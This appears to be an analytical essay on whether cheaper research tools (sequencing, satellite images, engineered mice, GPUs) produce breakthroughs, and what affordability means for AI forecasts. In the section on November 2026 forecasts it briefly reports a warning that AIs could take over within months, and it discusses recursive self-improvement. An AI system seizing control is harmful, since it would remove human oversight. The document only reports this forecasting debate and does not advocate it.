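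Large projects usually began before researchers could afford to sequence every genome in full. For the HapMap project, which catalogued common human variation between 2002 and 2005, that would have meant sequencing more than 250 genomes at a cost of perhaps $2.5 billion. Researchers sequenced selected regions instead, then checked more people for the variants they found. When the 1000 Genomes Project started in 2008, a genome cost $250,000 to $500,000, so researchers sequenced exomes and used low coverage for whole genomes. In 2019, researchers resequenced two thousand of the project's samples at full coverage for about $3 million.

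Price did delay some of this work. NHGRI discussed a version of the 1000 Genomes Project for more than a year before starting, partly because some advisers thought the information was not worth the cost. Sequencing was the main expense of a large genome project, whereas renting the GPUs for the Transformer cost much less than the researchers' pay. A fall in price was therefore more likely to decide whether a genome project happened.

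Researchers outside the large centres did not always have to wait for lower prices. From 2003, NHGRI paid for general sequencing capacity at its centres and let other scientists propose what to sequence. The centres eventually took on more than 250 projects comparing species or studying particular organisms. NHGRI funded twelve centres in 2000, but only three from 2008 to 2015. This arrangement resembles Hanson's suggestion to Moravec that a funder could concentrate expensive machines in a few places, except that outsiders could propose uses for them.

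Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand find that cheaper sequencing led to answers to old questions and to new questions that nobody had fully anticipated. Many of the new questions were refined versions of ones that geneticists had already studied a few genes at a time. They also say that attributing any particular advance entirely to cost is an oversimplification. Large rearrangements of DNA, for example, became harder to detect when the new machines arrived, because the cheaper method reads DNA in short pieces that often miss them. Hooker made a similar point about GPUs, which give an advantage to research ideas that run well on them.

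The chapter is a history by people who helped run the programme, and they warn that they may have missed developments outside it. It has no comparison group, no measure of how important each advance was, and no list of questions that stayed unanswered after sequencing became cheap. It shows that the projects came in a sensible order as prices fell, but it cannot show how many would have happened anyway.

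The price of sequencing fell slowly from late 2011 to early 2015, so those years can serve as a rough control period. According to Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, research did not slow. New centres searched for the causes of rare diseases, and sequencing moved into hospitals. This is evidence against the idea that progress needs prices to keep falling, but researchers may still have been benefiting from the huge drop just before.

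### More data, more papers and slower benefits

By October 2007, NHGRI's centres had sequenced about 563 billion bases since the record began. By May 2022, the total was about 35,000 times as large.

Papers grew much more steadily. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand counted publications with "Whole Genome Sequencing" in the title or abstract.

| Year | New publications | Average yearly growth since the previous count |
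|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 321 | – |
| 2005 | 1,040 | 27% |
| 2010 | 3,400 | 27% |
| 2018 | 25,400 | 29% |

Between 2005 and 2010, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 500-fold, but publications grew no faster than in the previous five years. This is weak evidence because it rests on only four counts of a single phrase, and publication growth might have stopped if sequencing had stayed expensive.

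Understanding of disease has grown unevenly. By sequencing tumours, researchers discovered nearly 300 genes that drive cancer, some of them in several organs. By 2019, association studies had also linked more than 70,000 variants to human traits, including common diseases such as diabetes. But most of the variants behind a common disease have weak effects and lie outside the genes, so researchers often cannot tell which gene a variant affects, and a long list of associations can explain little about how the disease works.

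Finding more of these variants takes larger and larger studies. The first study found one of the strongest effects with 146 people. *A new perspective on AMD pathogenesis*, a 2026 review, describes a later study of macular degeneration that compared 57,290 patients with 364,430 other people and linked 26 new regions of the genome to the disease. At today's price of about $50 a chip, testing that many people would cost about $21 million.

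Medical benefits came later still. The *CFH* gene helps control complement, a part of the immune system. The United States approved the first drugs for macular degeneration that act on complement in 2023, eighteen years after the gene studies. They slow the damage but don't restore sight. Studies of diseased eyes had also pointed to complement before 2005, so the gene studies were not the only basis for these drugs.

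*Genome sequencing*, a 2013 review of economic evidence, found five full papers on what sequencing cost and none on whether its medical benefits justified the expense. By then, the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen about 17,000-fold since 2001. The absence of studies doesn't show that sequencing had no benefit, and it has become much more useful to doctors since then. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand report that tumour sequencing is increasingly routine in cancer treatment, where it can help doctors choose a drug. The Century of Biology's *On AI Infrastructure in Biology* lists prenatal testing and cancer screening among the largest medical uses. Its author, a biotechnology investor, still concludes that genomics "didn't solve biology" or drug discovery.

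### Where the comparison with compute works

Sequencing and compute both became much cheaper soon after 2007, when new sequencers and programmable GPUs let researchers do many operations at once. Someone extrapolating from the average trend of earlier years would not have predicted either drop in price.

Lower prices also led people to buy more sequencing. NHGRI's yearly budget for its sequencing centres fell from about $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, but The Century of Biology estimates that total spending on modern sequencing has grown from nothing to about $10 billion a year. Researchers kept finding uses for sequencing. In 2022, they sequenced more than two million single cells in one experiment that switched off genes across the whole genome.

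Cheap work in both fields often depends on earlier, expensive work. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that "the $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment", because researchers match the pieces of DNA to a reference genome that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's reasoning stage was also cheap because the company had already paid for the base model.

The comparison is weakest for the most advanced AI systems. A human genome always has about three billion bases, so as the price of sequencing falls, a small laboratory can eventually do the same job as the richest centre. The leading AI systems have no fixed size, and by the time a small laboratory can afford to reproduce one, the best-funded companies have moved on to something larger.

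Although the size of one genome is fixed, a study may need many genomes or higher-quality ones. Two American programmes on common diseases together aim to sequence 300,000 whole genomes, which would cost about $158 million at NHGRI's 2022 figure. The definition of a good genome has also changed. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put the cost of a high-quality one, built from long pieces, at about $20,000, far above the price of an ordinary genome. Large centres therefore keep an advantage on questions that need many people or better data, and that part of genomics looks more like AI.

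A sequencing run also usually produces usable data even if it does not find the gene the researcher hoped for, while a failed training run may leave nothing worth keeping. Gwern's argument about the price of failed experiments is therefore much weaker for sequencing, where funders could pay $300 million for a draft genome and be fairly sure of getting one.

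## Studies of research tools that suddenly became cheap or easy to get

While sequencing became cheaper, research budgets, public databases and the number of trained geneticists also changed, so a record of falling costs cannot show which of these changes led to a discovery. Demand for research can also bring prices down, as it did when the Human Genome Project paid for new sequencing technology because researchers wanted more genomes.

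Economists who study science get around this by looking for cases in which access to a tool changed suddenly, for reasons that its users did not control. They also need a comparison group, which is similar research where access stayed the same. The usual calculation, called difference-in-differences, is

effect = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁),

where *T* is the output of the group whose access improved, *C* is the output of the comparison group, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Suppose papers using a newly cheap tool rise from 100 to 180 a year, while papers using a similar tool at an unchanged price rise from 100 to 130. The first tool gained 80 papers, but about 30 of them would probably have appeared anyway, so the estimated effect is 50.

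This comparison assumes that both groups would have grown equally if access had not changed. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups grew similarly before the change.

### Satellite images

Landsat is a series of American satellites that has recorded images of the Earth's surface since 1972. From 1985 to 1995 a private operator ran the programme, charged $4,400 an image and did not let buyers share images. When the government took Landsat back in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images for free. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) estimates that an average study needed at least six images, so its data cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000.

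Both sums are between $10,000 and $100,000, even in 2025 dollars, so the price cut alone did not make a typical study affordable on any test budget that had been too small before. Free sharing could make it affordable on every test budget, because researchers paid nothing for images they got from a colleague.

By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some areas with many clear images and others with few. Better access should matter more in areas with more clear images, so Nagaraj and colleagues compared areas above the median number with those below it. Their data cover about 24,000 publications up to 2005 and almost 3,000 areas, each about 115 miles on each side.

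After 1995, the number of papers per area tripled in the well-covered areas relative to the others. The chance that an area had any paper in a given year rose by only about half, so much of the gain came from more papers on areas that already had one.

Newcomers also widened the range of research. Papers by authors new to Landsat covered 3,982 places that nobody had studied with it before, compared with 1,965 for papers that included an earlier user. Their abstracts introduced more new words, 2.49 per paper compared with 1.73. One new subject was the spread of disease by a freshwater snail in China's Sichuan province. Growth was strongest among authors in poorer countries and at universities outside the world's top 50. These findings about range are weaker evidence of cause because they are not based on comparing well-covered areas with poorly covered ones.

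The price and the sharing rules changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Interest in the well-covered areas might also have grown after 1995 for some other reason. This explanation is less likely because Landsat research again grew faster in a second comparison, with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science.

### Engineered mice

Geneticists often study disease in mice whose genes they have altered. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of making such mice, known as Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required yearly reports on experiments, limited the exchange of mice between laboratories and entitled DuPont to revenue from any product that resulted. A laboratory that refused these terms could try to make its own mouse, but doing so took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

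In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that removed these conditions for academics. After that, a researcher only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

The mice that are easiest to get may also be the most useful, so simply counting how often researchers used each mouse would be misleading. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) therefore compared changes over time. Most of the comparison mice were made with a third method, called knock-out. The University of Utah held a patent on this method but never enforced it, so access to those mice stayed the same. The study followed 2,171 mice, including 130 covered by the agreements, and measured each mouse's use by counting later papers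 that cited the article introducing it.

Citations to the newly accessible mice rose 30% relative to the others. Most of the increase came from senior authors who had never cited a particular mouse before. Their citations rose 38%, while the 13% rise among earlier users could have been due to chance. The range of topics also widened. The number of keywords new to research on a mouse rose 26%, while the number of familiar keywords did not rise. In the version published in 2016, Murray and colleagues also found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which is the usual worry about weakening patents.

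Some researchers may have switched from knock-out mice to the newly available ones, in which case part of the 30% would be research that moved from one mouse to another. Switching would barely change the comparison group's average, because there were nearly 16 comparison mice for each affected one. The Cre-lox result is less certain than the overall one because it rests on only 28 mice. DuPont's conditions were mainly a legal obstacle, so the study is better evidence about the effect of gaining permission than about the effect of a lower price.

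### A computer network and a motion sensor

Bitnet, an early forerunner of the internet, let universities exchange email and data files. Three institutions had joined by the end of 1981 and 225 by 1990. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) used the dates when universities joined to study collaboration among 270 American universities in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. It compared pairs of universities that had both joined with pairs in which one or neither had.

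Joint papers became about 40% more common once both universities were connected, but not when only one was, as one would expect if the network itself caused the increase. Collaboration also did not rise in the years before a connection. The increase was largest, at 133%, for pairs of a top-ranked and a middle-ranked university, especially if they were close together. These increases started from a low base, since an average pair published together in only about one year out of 750.

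Middle-ranked universities published more in these journals after joining, but the total number of papers in the journals stayed roughly the same, so the study cannot show whether the field as a whole produced more.

The main weakness of Agrawal and Goldfarb's study is that universities chose when to join the network. An ambitious department might have pushed for a connection and for outside partners at the same time. To rule this out, the study needed a factor that affected when a university joined but had no other effect on collaboration, and it had none.

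A later study, *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022), found a similar pattern in inventions. It reports that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after their universities joined Bitnet, mainly in new teams, while company inventors without such connections did not.

The closest parallel to gaming GPUs is Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for a video-game console. After hackers got it to work for other purposes, motion sensing suddenly became much cheaper for researchers. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Florenta Teodoridis found that teams then had less need of motion-sensing specialists. Specialists from other fields joined in by working with generalists, who know several areas, and this widened the range of knowledge that teams combined.

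*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) treats the Kinect as a technology that automated part of the research. It therefore saved skilled work as well as money, which makes its effect hard to attribute to price alone. GPUs also saved both once CUDA arrived.

### More papers or better ones

Two of the studies measured something close to a rise in leading discoveries, the only result that would bear directly on capability jumps. In the well-covered Landsat areas, the number of papers that went on to receive at least 100 citations increased sixfold, compared with threefold for all papers. Such papers were very rare, at about one a year for every 500 areas, so the sixfold increase is less impressive than it sounds. Citations to the newly accessible mice rose 41% in the 50 most influential journals, compared with 30% in all journals.

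In both fields, the most noticed work grew at least as fast as the rest. This counts against the idea that cheaper tools lead only to minor papers by people who previously could not afford to do research.

Citation counts are a poor substitute for measuring ability directly. A satellite paper can collect 100 citations because it contains a useful map, and an influential journal publishes a full set of papers even in years with little progress. Neither field had a fixed test of ability like ImageNet.

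These studies give good evidence that cheaper tools lead more people to try more things, but very little that jumps follow.

### Who gained from deep learning after 2012

*The De-democratization of AI* (2020) applies a similar method to AI research. Ahmed and Wahed studied the effect of AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which surprised most researchers and persuaded them that GPUs could train much better networks. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, which deep learning had affected much less.

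Ahmed and Wahed built a synthetic control for the AI conferences, a weighted mixture of the other conferences that matched the AI conferences' record before 2012. They used the mixture's record after 2012 to estimate what would have happened to AI conferences without deep learning. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if deep learning had arrived in 2009 and found no significant effect.

The table shows the estimated change in papers per AI conference per year. The third column counts a paper once for every group that has an author on it, and the last column divides credit for each paper among its authors.

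| Group | Average papers per conference, all subjects | Change after 2012 | Change with papers divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 23 | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | +4 (could be chance) | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | 0 | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 | −7 |

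Cheap GPUs do not seem to have opened up AI research to lower-ranked universities, which lost ground while the richest companies and universities pulled ahead. Lower-ranked universities did gain ground with Landsat images.

By 2012, a capable gaming GPU had been affordable for about four years, and prices did not suddenly change that year. AlexNet showed people the value of such cards, and many organisations then wanted GPUs and people who could use them at the same time. Large companies could pay for both. Cheap GPUs may have allowed a student to make the discovery, which then made much larger amounts of computing worth buying. In that case, cheap access could explain AlexNet but not the years that followed.

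The timing supports this account. The large technology companies' gain was small until 2014, then grew to about 180 papers per conference in 2019. This matches OpenAI's dates for when large projects began training on many GPUs.

The evidence that computing caused the split is much weaker than the evidence that the split happened. Ahmed and Wahed found that companies' presence rose with the compute used in the best-known AI systems. But they had only one compute figure per year, so anything else that grew after 2012, such as salaries or private datasets, would fit the rise about as well.

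They also compared the words in abstracts at AAAI, one of the ten AI conferences. Large companies and top universities mentioned GPUs more often. Lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and about the cost of computation. The difference could reflect a shortage of computing, but also a shortage of people trained in deep learning. Companies were hiring those people away from universities. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

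The paper counts also overstate how separate the gains of companies and top universities were. Companies of all sizes gained about 41 papers per conference that they wrote with universities, and only 8 that they wrote alone. About 26 of the joint papers had an author from a top-50 university, so the same paper often counts as a gain for both groups. That is why both gains roughly halve when credit for each paper is divided among its authors.

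The estimated losses are closer to losses of share than of output, because the estimates adjust for the size of each conference. A lower-ranked university could have published more AI papers than before and still have lost share because the conferences grew faster. Like the studies of mice and satellites, this one counts publications, so it does not show which groups produced the capability jumps.

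### How a study could isolate the effect of compute

None of these events changed only the price of compute. Grants of computing time or cloud credits come closer to isolating the effect of compute, because they give a team more of it without changing what anyone knows about its value. Comparing all the teams that received grants with all those that did not would still be misleading, because reviewers try to choose the best proposals.

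A fairer comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost. ACCESS, an American programme that shares out time on research computers, approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review, so its large grants might suit this design.

A lottery among equally good applications would be better still. The timing is favourable in the United States, because the centre that will run the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource is still deciding how the permanent version will work. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for the centre in September 2026, and that the resource had been a pilot until then.

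Such a lottery could also vary the size of the grants, with half of the compute going to many teams in small grants and the other half going to a hundredth as many teams in grants a hundred times as large. This would directly test what Hanson and Moravec argued about in 1998. The small grants should produce more capability jumps in total if the cheap-access explanation is right, and the large grants should produce more if the largest-budget explanation is right.

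The experiment would have to be large because jumps are rare. Suppose 2% of teams without a grant and 4% of teams with one produced a jump during the study. The study would need about 1,140 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than the American pilot supported in its first two and a half years.

A smaller trial could measure a more common outcome, such as each team's progress on a benchmark that the organisers chose in advance. It could also record whether developers of large models later adopted a team's method, though that would take longer.

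The GPU price rises of 2026 would be easier to study, because they have already happened. A laboratory that bought RTX 5090s in 2025 could carry on as before, while one that needed them in late 2026 could buy fewer than half as many for the same money. Comparing the two kinds of laboratory would be reasonable if the date of a laboratory's last purchase depended mainly on when an earlier grant came through, since that date would then have little to do with the quality of the laboratory's ideas.

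Comparing all AI research before and after the price rise would be much less informative. Demand from AI companies helped push prices up, so a boom in AI could have produced both higher prices and more breakthroughs. A price rise caused by buyers outside AI, such as cryptocurrency miners, would avoid this problem.

Either kind of study would have to follow researchers for several years. After a two-year allowance for publication delays, citations to the newly accessible mice were 22% higher for the next three years and 43% higher after that. With Bitnet, most of the rise in collaboration came two and three years after a connection.

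## What the evidence means for forecasting AI

In his 1998 paper, Moravec expected that computers matching the human brain's processing power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He also thought AI research would have to wait until such power was affordable. More than half of the decade has now passed, so we can check both predictions.

### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs did a similar job. He estimated that the retina makes about a million detections of edges or movement at once, and repeats them ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

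1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume, is the weakest. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons instead gives 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the volume-based estimate.

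Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose chess power equalled 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but nobody had measured that efficiency. The fraction is Deep Blue's speed divided by the estimate, and an estimate of 30 million or 300 million MIPS would have given a tenth or a hundredth, which would have sounded just as reasonable.

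### When $1,000 bought that much computing

If one FLOP counts as one instruction, 100 million MIPS equals 100 trillion FLOP/s. The best gaming cards of 2013 to 2015 cost about $1,000 and had peak speeds of about 6 trillion FLOP/s. A 17-fold increase in speed at the same price would take eight years if price-performance grows 1.41-fold a year, and eleven years at 1.3-fold. Cards at that price would therefore reach the threshold between 2021 and 2026.

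Actual products are consistent with this. Nvidia announced the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Its peak speed is about 105 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

| How to count | When about $1,000 in 1998 money was enough |
|---|---|
| 1 million MIPS, scaling by neurons | By 2010 |
| 100 million MIPS, peak 16-bit speed | By 2020 |
| 100 million MIPS, peak 32-bit speed | 2025 |
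| 100 million MIPS, at 30% of peak 32-bit speed | About 2029, at 1.3-fold a year |
| 100 million MIPS on an ordinary processor | Not yet |

The 2025 date is fragile because the card's price rose back above the budget within a year. Still, the threshold falls in the 2020s or earlier by four of the five counts, and an error of a few years is small for a forecast made in 1998.

The same method can also fail badly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023. The RTX 5090 is about 200 times too slow, a gap that would take twenty years to close at 1.3-fold progress a year. Moravec's hardware forecast did better mainly because he thought matching a brain would take much less computing.

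### What AI could do in 1998 and in 2026

In 1998 computers could take dictation, read printed text and beat the world chess champion. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half-century, or by about 2048.

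AI progress has followed the order on Moravec's map fairly well. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that by late 2026 AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Yet the AI researcher Ege Erdil expected robots to fold laundry at human speed only in 2027. The map is less informative about writing and conversation, where language models improved much sooner than robots did at hand-eye coordination.

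Moravec was wrong about who would pay for the hardware. He wrote that machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million, and companies were willing to pay because they could sell copies of the trained model to millions of customers.

Moravec partly anticipated this. In the same paper, he predicted that large computers "at the factory" would learn from huge training sets, and that makers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. He guessed that the large computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the small ones. Grok 4's training used 200,000 chips. If he had applied this idea to the research itself, he might have expected the first breakthroughs to come from whoever owned the large computers.

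### The dispute over Moravec's method

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) attacked forecasts of this kind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In the essay's imagined dialogue, Moravec, speaking in 1988, predicts AGI for about 2010 because supercomputers will then match the brain.

Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The computing power available rises over time, and the amount AGI needs falls as knowledge grows, so the two must eventually meet, but forecasters can't tell when from the first trend alone.

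Yudkowsky's best argument is an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because people can see that brains and chips use energy very differently. Yudkowsky thought that they use computation just as differently, and that forecasters missed this because they understood computation less well than energy.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that the computing used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. A forecast based on inputs should therefore focus on the input that changes most. Shulman admitted that AI was years behind Moravec's predictions, but thought Moravec's method looked good for such a hard problem, since the AI boom had arrived at about the amount of computing Moravec predicted.

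Gwern answered that the 1998 paper predicts only cheap hardware in the 2020s. On this reading, affordable computing lets serious research begin, and results follow after some unstated delay. Gwern had already written in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that forecasts like Moravec's were holding up. Gwern's reading is fair to the paper, but it makes the forecast harder to refute, because if the delay can be any length, no AGI date after the 2020s would count against it.

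The quoted passages from Moravec's 1988 book do not support using 2010 as an example of a failed AGI forecast. Yudkowsky told Gwern that Moravec might have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had probably misread Moravec. Christiano cited a passage in which Moravec predicted that human-equivalent computing would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Other commenters found passages in which Moravec predicted human-level machines 40 or 50 years after the book, in 2028 or 2038.

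The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy raised a better objection to Shulman: even if the number of researchers stays constant, they can keep improving algorithms. No amount of extra hardware would turn a 1960s chatbot into GPT-3. Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that each algorithm works well only over a certain range of computing, and that researchers find the next one when available computing exceeds the range of the last one. If so, growth in computing still determines how fast AI improves. Kosoy found it suspicious that performance would keep rising smoothly with computing while the algorithms changed completely.

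Yudkowsky is right that we can't predict when AGI will arrive from hardware alone. The range in the table above, from 2010 to sometime after 2026, comes from different ways of measuring the same machine and doesn't account for algorithms. But hardware prices can rule out some dates. Nobody could have trained GPT-3 in 1998, even if they had known how. Moravec's method gave a useful lower limit and a rough guess at the right decade, which is more than most forecasts of the time provided.

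### Whose budget sets the date?

Moravec's forecast assumed a $1,000 computer, but two later forecasts assumed a much richer buyer. In 2017 the investor Peter McCluskey asked when a large organisation would be willing to pay for human-level hardware. He used a range of 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP/s for the brain, and that much computing then cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour. He thought organisations might pay nearly $100 million an hour if they knew that AGI would result, but that in practice they would wait until the hourly price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million.

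Human-level hardware, taken to be 10^19 FLOP/s at a price of $500,000 an hour, was already affordable in about 2017. McCluskey then added 10 to 30 years for research, because developers would have to train many systems before one worked, and concluded that AGI would most likely arrive in the mid-to-late 2030s.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a more detailed model in 2020. It estimates how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It also estimates when the largest project could afford that much computing. *Biological Anchors* gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

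Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits Cotra with predicting the current boom but considers the 2050s date no longer plausible, since most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

A short formula shows what happens to either forecast if an individual has to pay. Let *C* be what the computing would cost today and *B* the buyer's budget. Each year, hardware gives *h* times as much computing per dollar, better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of *a*, and the budget grows *s*-fold. The number of years until the buyer can afford it is

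*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*h* × *a* × *s*).

The 10^19 FLOP/s in McCluskey's forecast is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. Renting them for a year at October 2026 prices would cost about $240 million. He counted only cheaper hardware, so the example uses *h* = 1.3 and leaves *a* and *s* at 1.

Cotra gave even odds that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. If better algorithms have since divided that requirement by three each year for six years, it would now be 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP, which would cost about $350 trillion. The example keeps *a* = 3 and starts the largest project at $1 billion.

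| Buyer | McCluskey's middle estimate | Cotra's middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisation, budget growing 2.4-fold a year | About 2017 (his own date, with no budget growth) | 2032 |
| Large organisation, budget fixed at $1 billion | – | 2036 |
| Individual with $100,000 | 2056 | 2042 |
| Individual with $10,000 | 2065 | 2044 |
| Individual with $1,000 | 2074 | 2046 |

Replacing the organisation with a person who has $100,000 delays McCluskey's threshold by about 40 years and Cotra's by about ten. Cotra's delay is shorter because the example relies mostly on better algorithms and assumes they help individuals as much as companies. Individuals probably benefit less. If algorithms improved only 1.9-fold a year for small training runs, as Forethought's rough figures suggest, the $100,000 date would move from 2042 to 2051.

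The 2032 date also calls for caution because it assumes somebody will spend about $150 billion on one training run. It is also twenty years earlier than Cotra's own median, so Cotra must have expected slower growth in at least one of the three rates.

Uncertainty about how much compute the brain uses affects forecasts even more than the choice of buyer does. McCluskey's middle estimate is 100,000 times Moravec's, a difference that takes 44 years to close if compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year. Moravec's lower estimate is why he could assume an individual's budget of $1,000 and still arrive at a date in the 2020s.

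### A procedure for using affordability in a forecast

The record since 2012 suggests that price thresholds help with some forecasts but are nearly useless for others. A forecaster can account for this in five steps.

1. Name the ability and give a range for the training compute it needs with today's methods. A range of less than a factor of ten is rarely honest for something nobody has built.
2. Use the formula to date the threshold for the largest projects and for all three individual budgets. Try hardware growth from 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, and for individuals use a slower rate of algorithmic progress.
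3. Add a lag of anything from zero to ten years. AlexNet came between zero and five years after its thresholds, and the Transformer came one year after its $10,000 threshold and ten years after its $100,000 one.
4. Decide how much weight the individual threshold deserves by counting how many recent breakthroughs of the same kind an individual could have paid for.
5. Combine the result with a forecast based on other evidence, such as benchmark trends, and write down both so that someone can later check whether the threshold helped.

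Suppose the ability is a narrow one, such as predicting how a class of molecules behaves, and the compute it needs first costs less than $10,000 at the start of 2028. If every lag from zero to ten years is equally likely, the chance of a breakthrough by the start of 2030 is 20%. Suppose a forecast based on benchmark trends gives 50%. In 2022, 19 of the 59 notable training runs with a compute estimate cost less than $10,000, so the threshold forecast gets about a third of the weight and the benchmark forecast gets the rest. The combined forecast is 40%.

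That weight may be too high, because none of the 22 runs from the first nine months of 2025 were that cheap. For general abilities, such as writing software or answering questions on any subject, the weight should be close to zero, because none of the general systems that led the field after 2020 fit an individual's budget. The price of a gaming card then hardly affects the forecast, which stays at about 50%.

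Forecasters should again give more weight to whether individual researchers can afford the compute if small groups start to produce general abilities first. That weight would also be higher in a forecast about new methods, since seven of the 17 methods from 2022 to 2024 in Barnett's catalogue cost less than $100,000 to test.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Many forecasters changed their forecast dates in late 2026, after the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of these changes, including Christiano's warning that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

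Patel had expected superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best human experts, to take most of a decade. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) featured Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

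Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI research using a fixed amount of computing power, the resulting better systems improve it further, and ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

The first four steps of the procedure do little to settle whether Patel or Erdil is right, because full automation is as general as an ability can be and the individual threshold therefore gets almost no weight. The formula does show that the rate of algorithmic progress matters more than the rate of hardware improvement. From 2030 to 2040, hardware that improves 1.3-fold a year becomes 14 times cheaper, while algorithms that improve threefold a year cut the computing needed 59,000-fold. If AI systems could produce those algorithmic gains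 in six months, the gap between Patel's date and Erdil's could nearly disappear even if chip prices did not fall.

The forecasters' revisions are further evidence against using the cheap-access explanation to predict general AI. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI to take another three decades. Erdil's median has since moved to 2040. Patel's expected date became several years earlier during 2026, the same year gaming cards became much more expensive. Someone relying on the cheap-access explanation would have moved the dates later.

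Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree partly about whether researchers can find better algorithms through small experiments, and evidence about affordability could still help answer that. If they can, a fixed stock of computing is less of an obstacle, and Kokotajlo's view is more likely to be right. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, AI researchers will run short of computing however clever they are, as Erdil suspects. Barnett's catalogue slightly favours Erdil's view, because the computing used to develop a typical method roughly doubled each year.

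Patel also cites a counterargument from Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining known ideas. If costs fell 1.3-fold a year, its published experiments would have cost about $12,000 in 2015, compared with $7,000 in 2017. If Douglas is right, the Transformer came late because nobody had connected the ideas, which AI systems might do very well. But the right combination is easy to see in hindsight, and nobody has counted the equally promising combinations that failed.

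*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study in which Patel's team and the Princeton student Jerry Han compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better network designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and AI-generated text. The study cost at most about $100,000 in computing, so a small group could afford to find out which past improvements had mattered, but finding the next one may cost much more.

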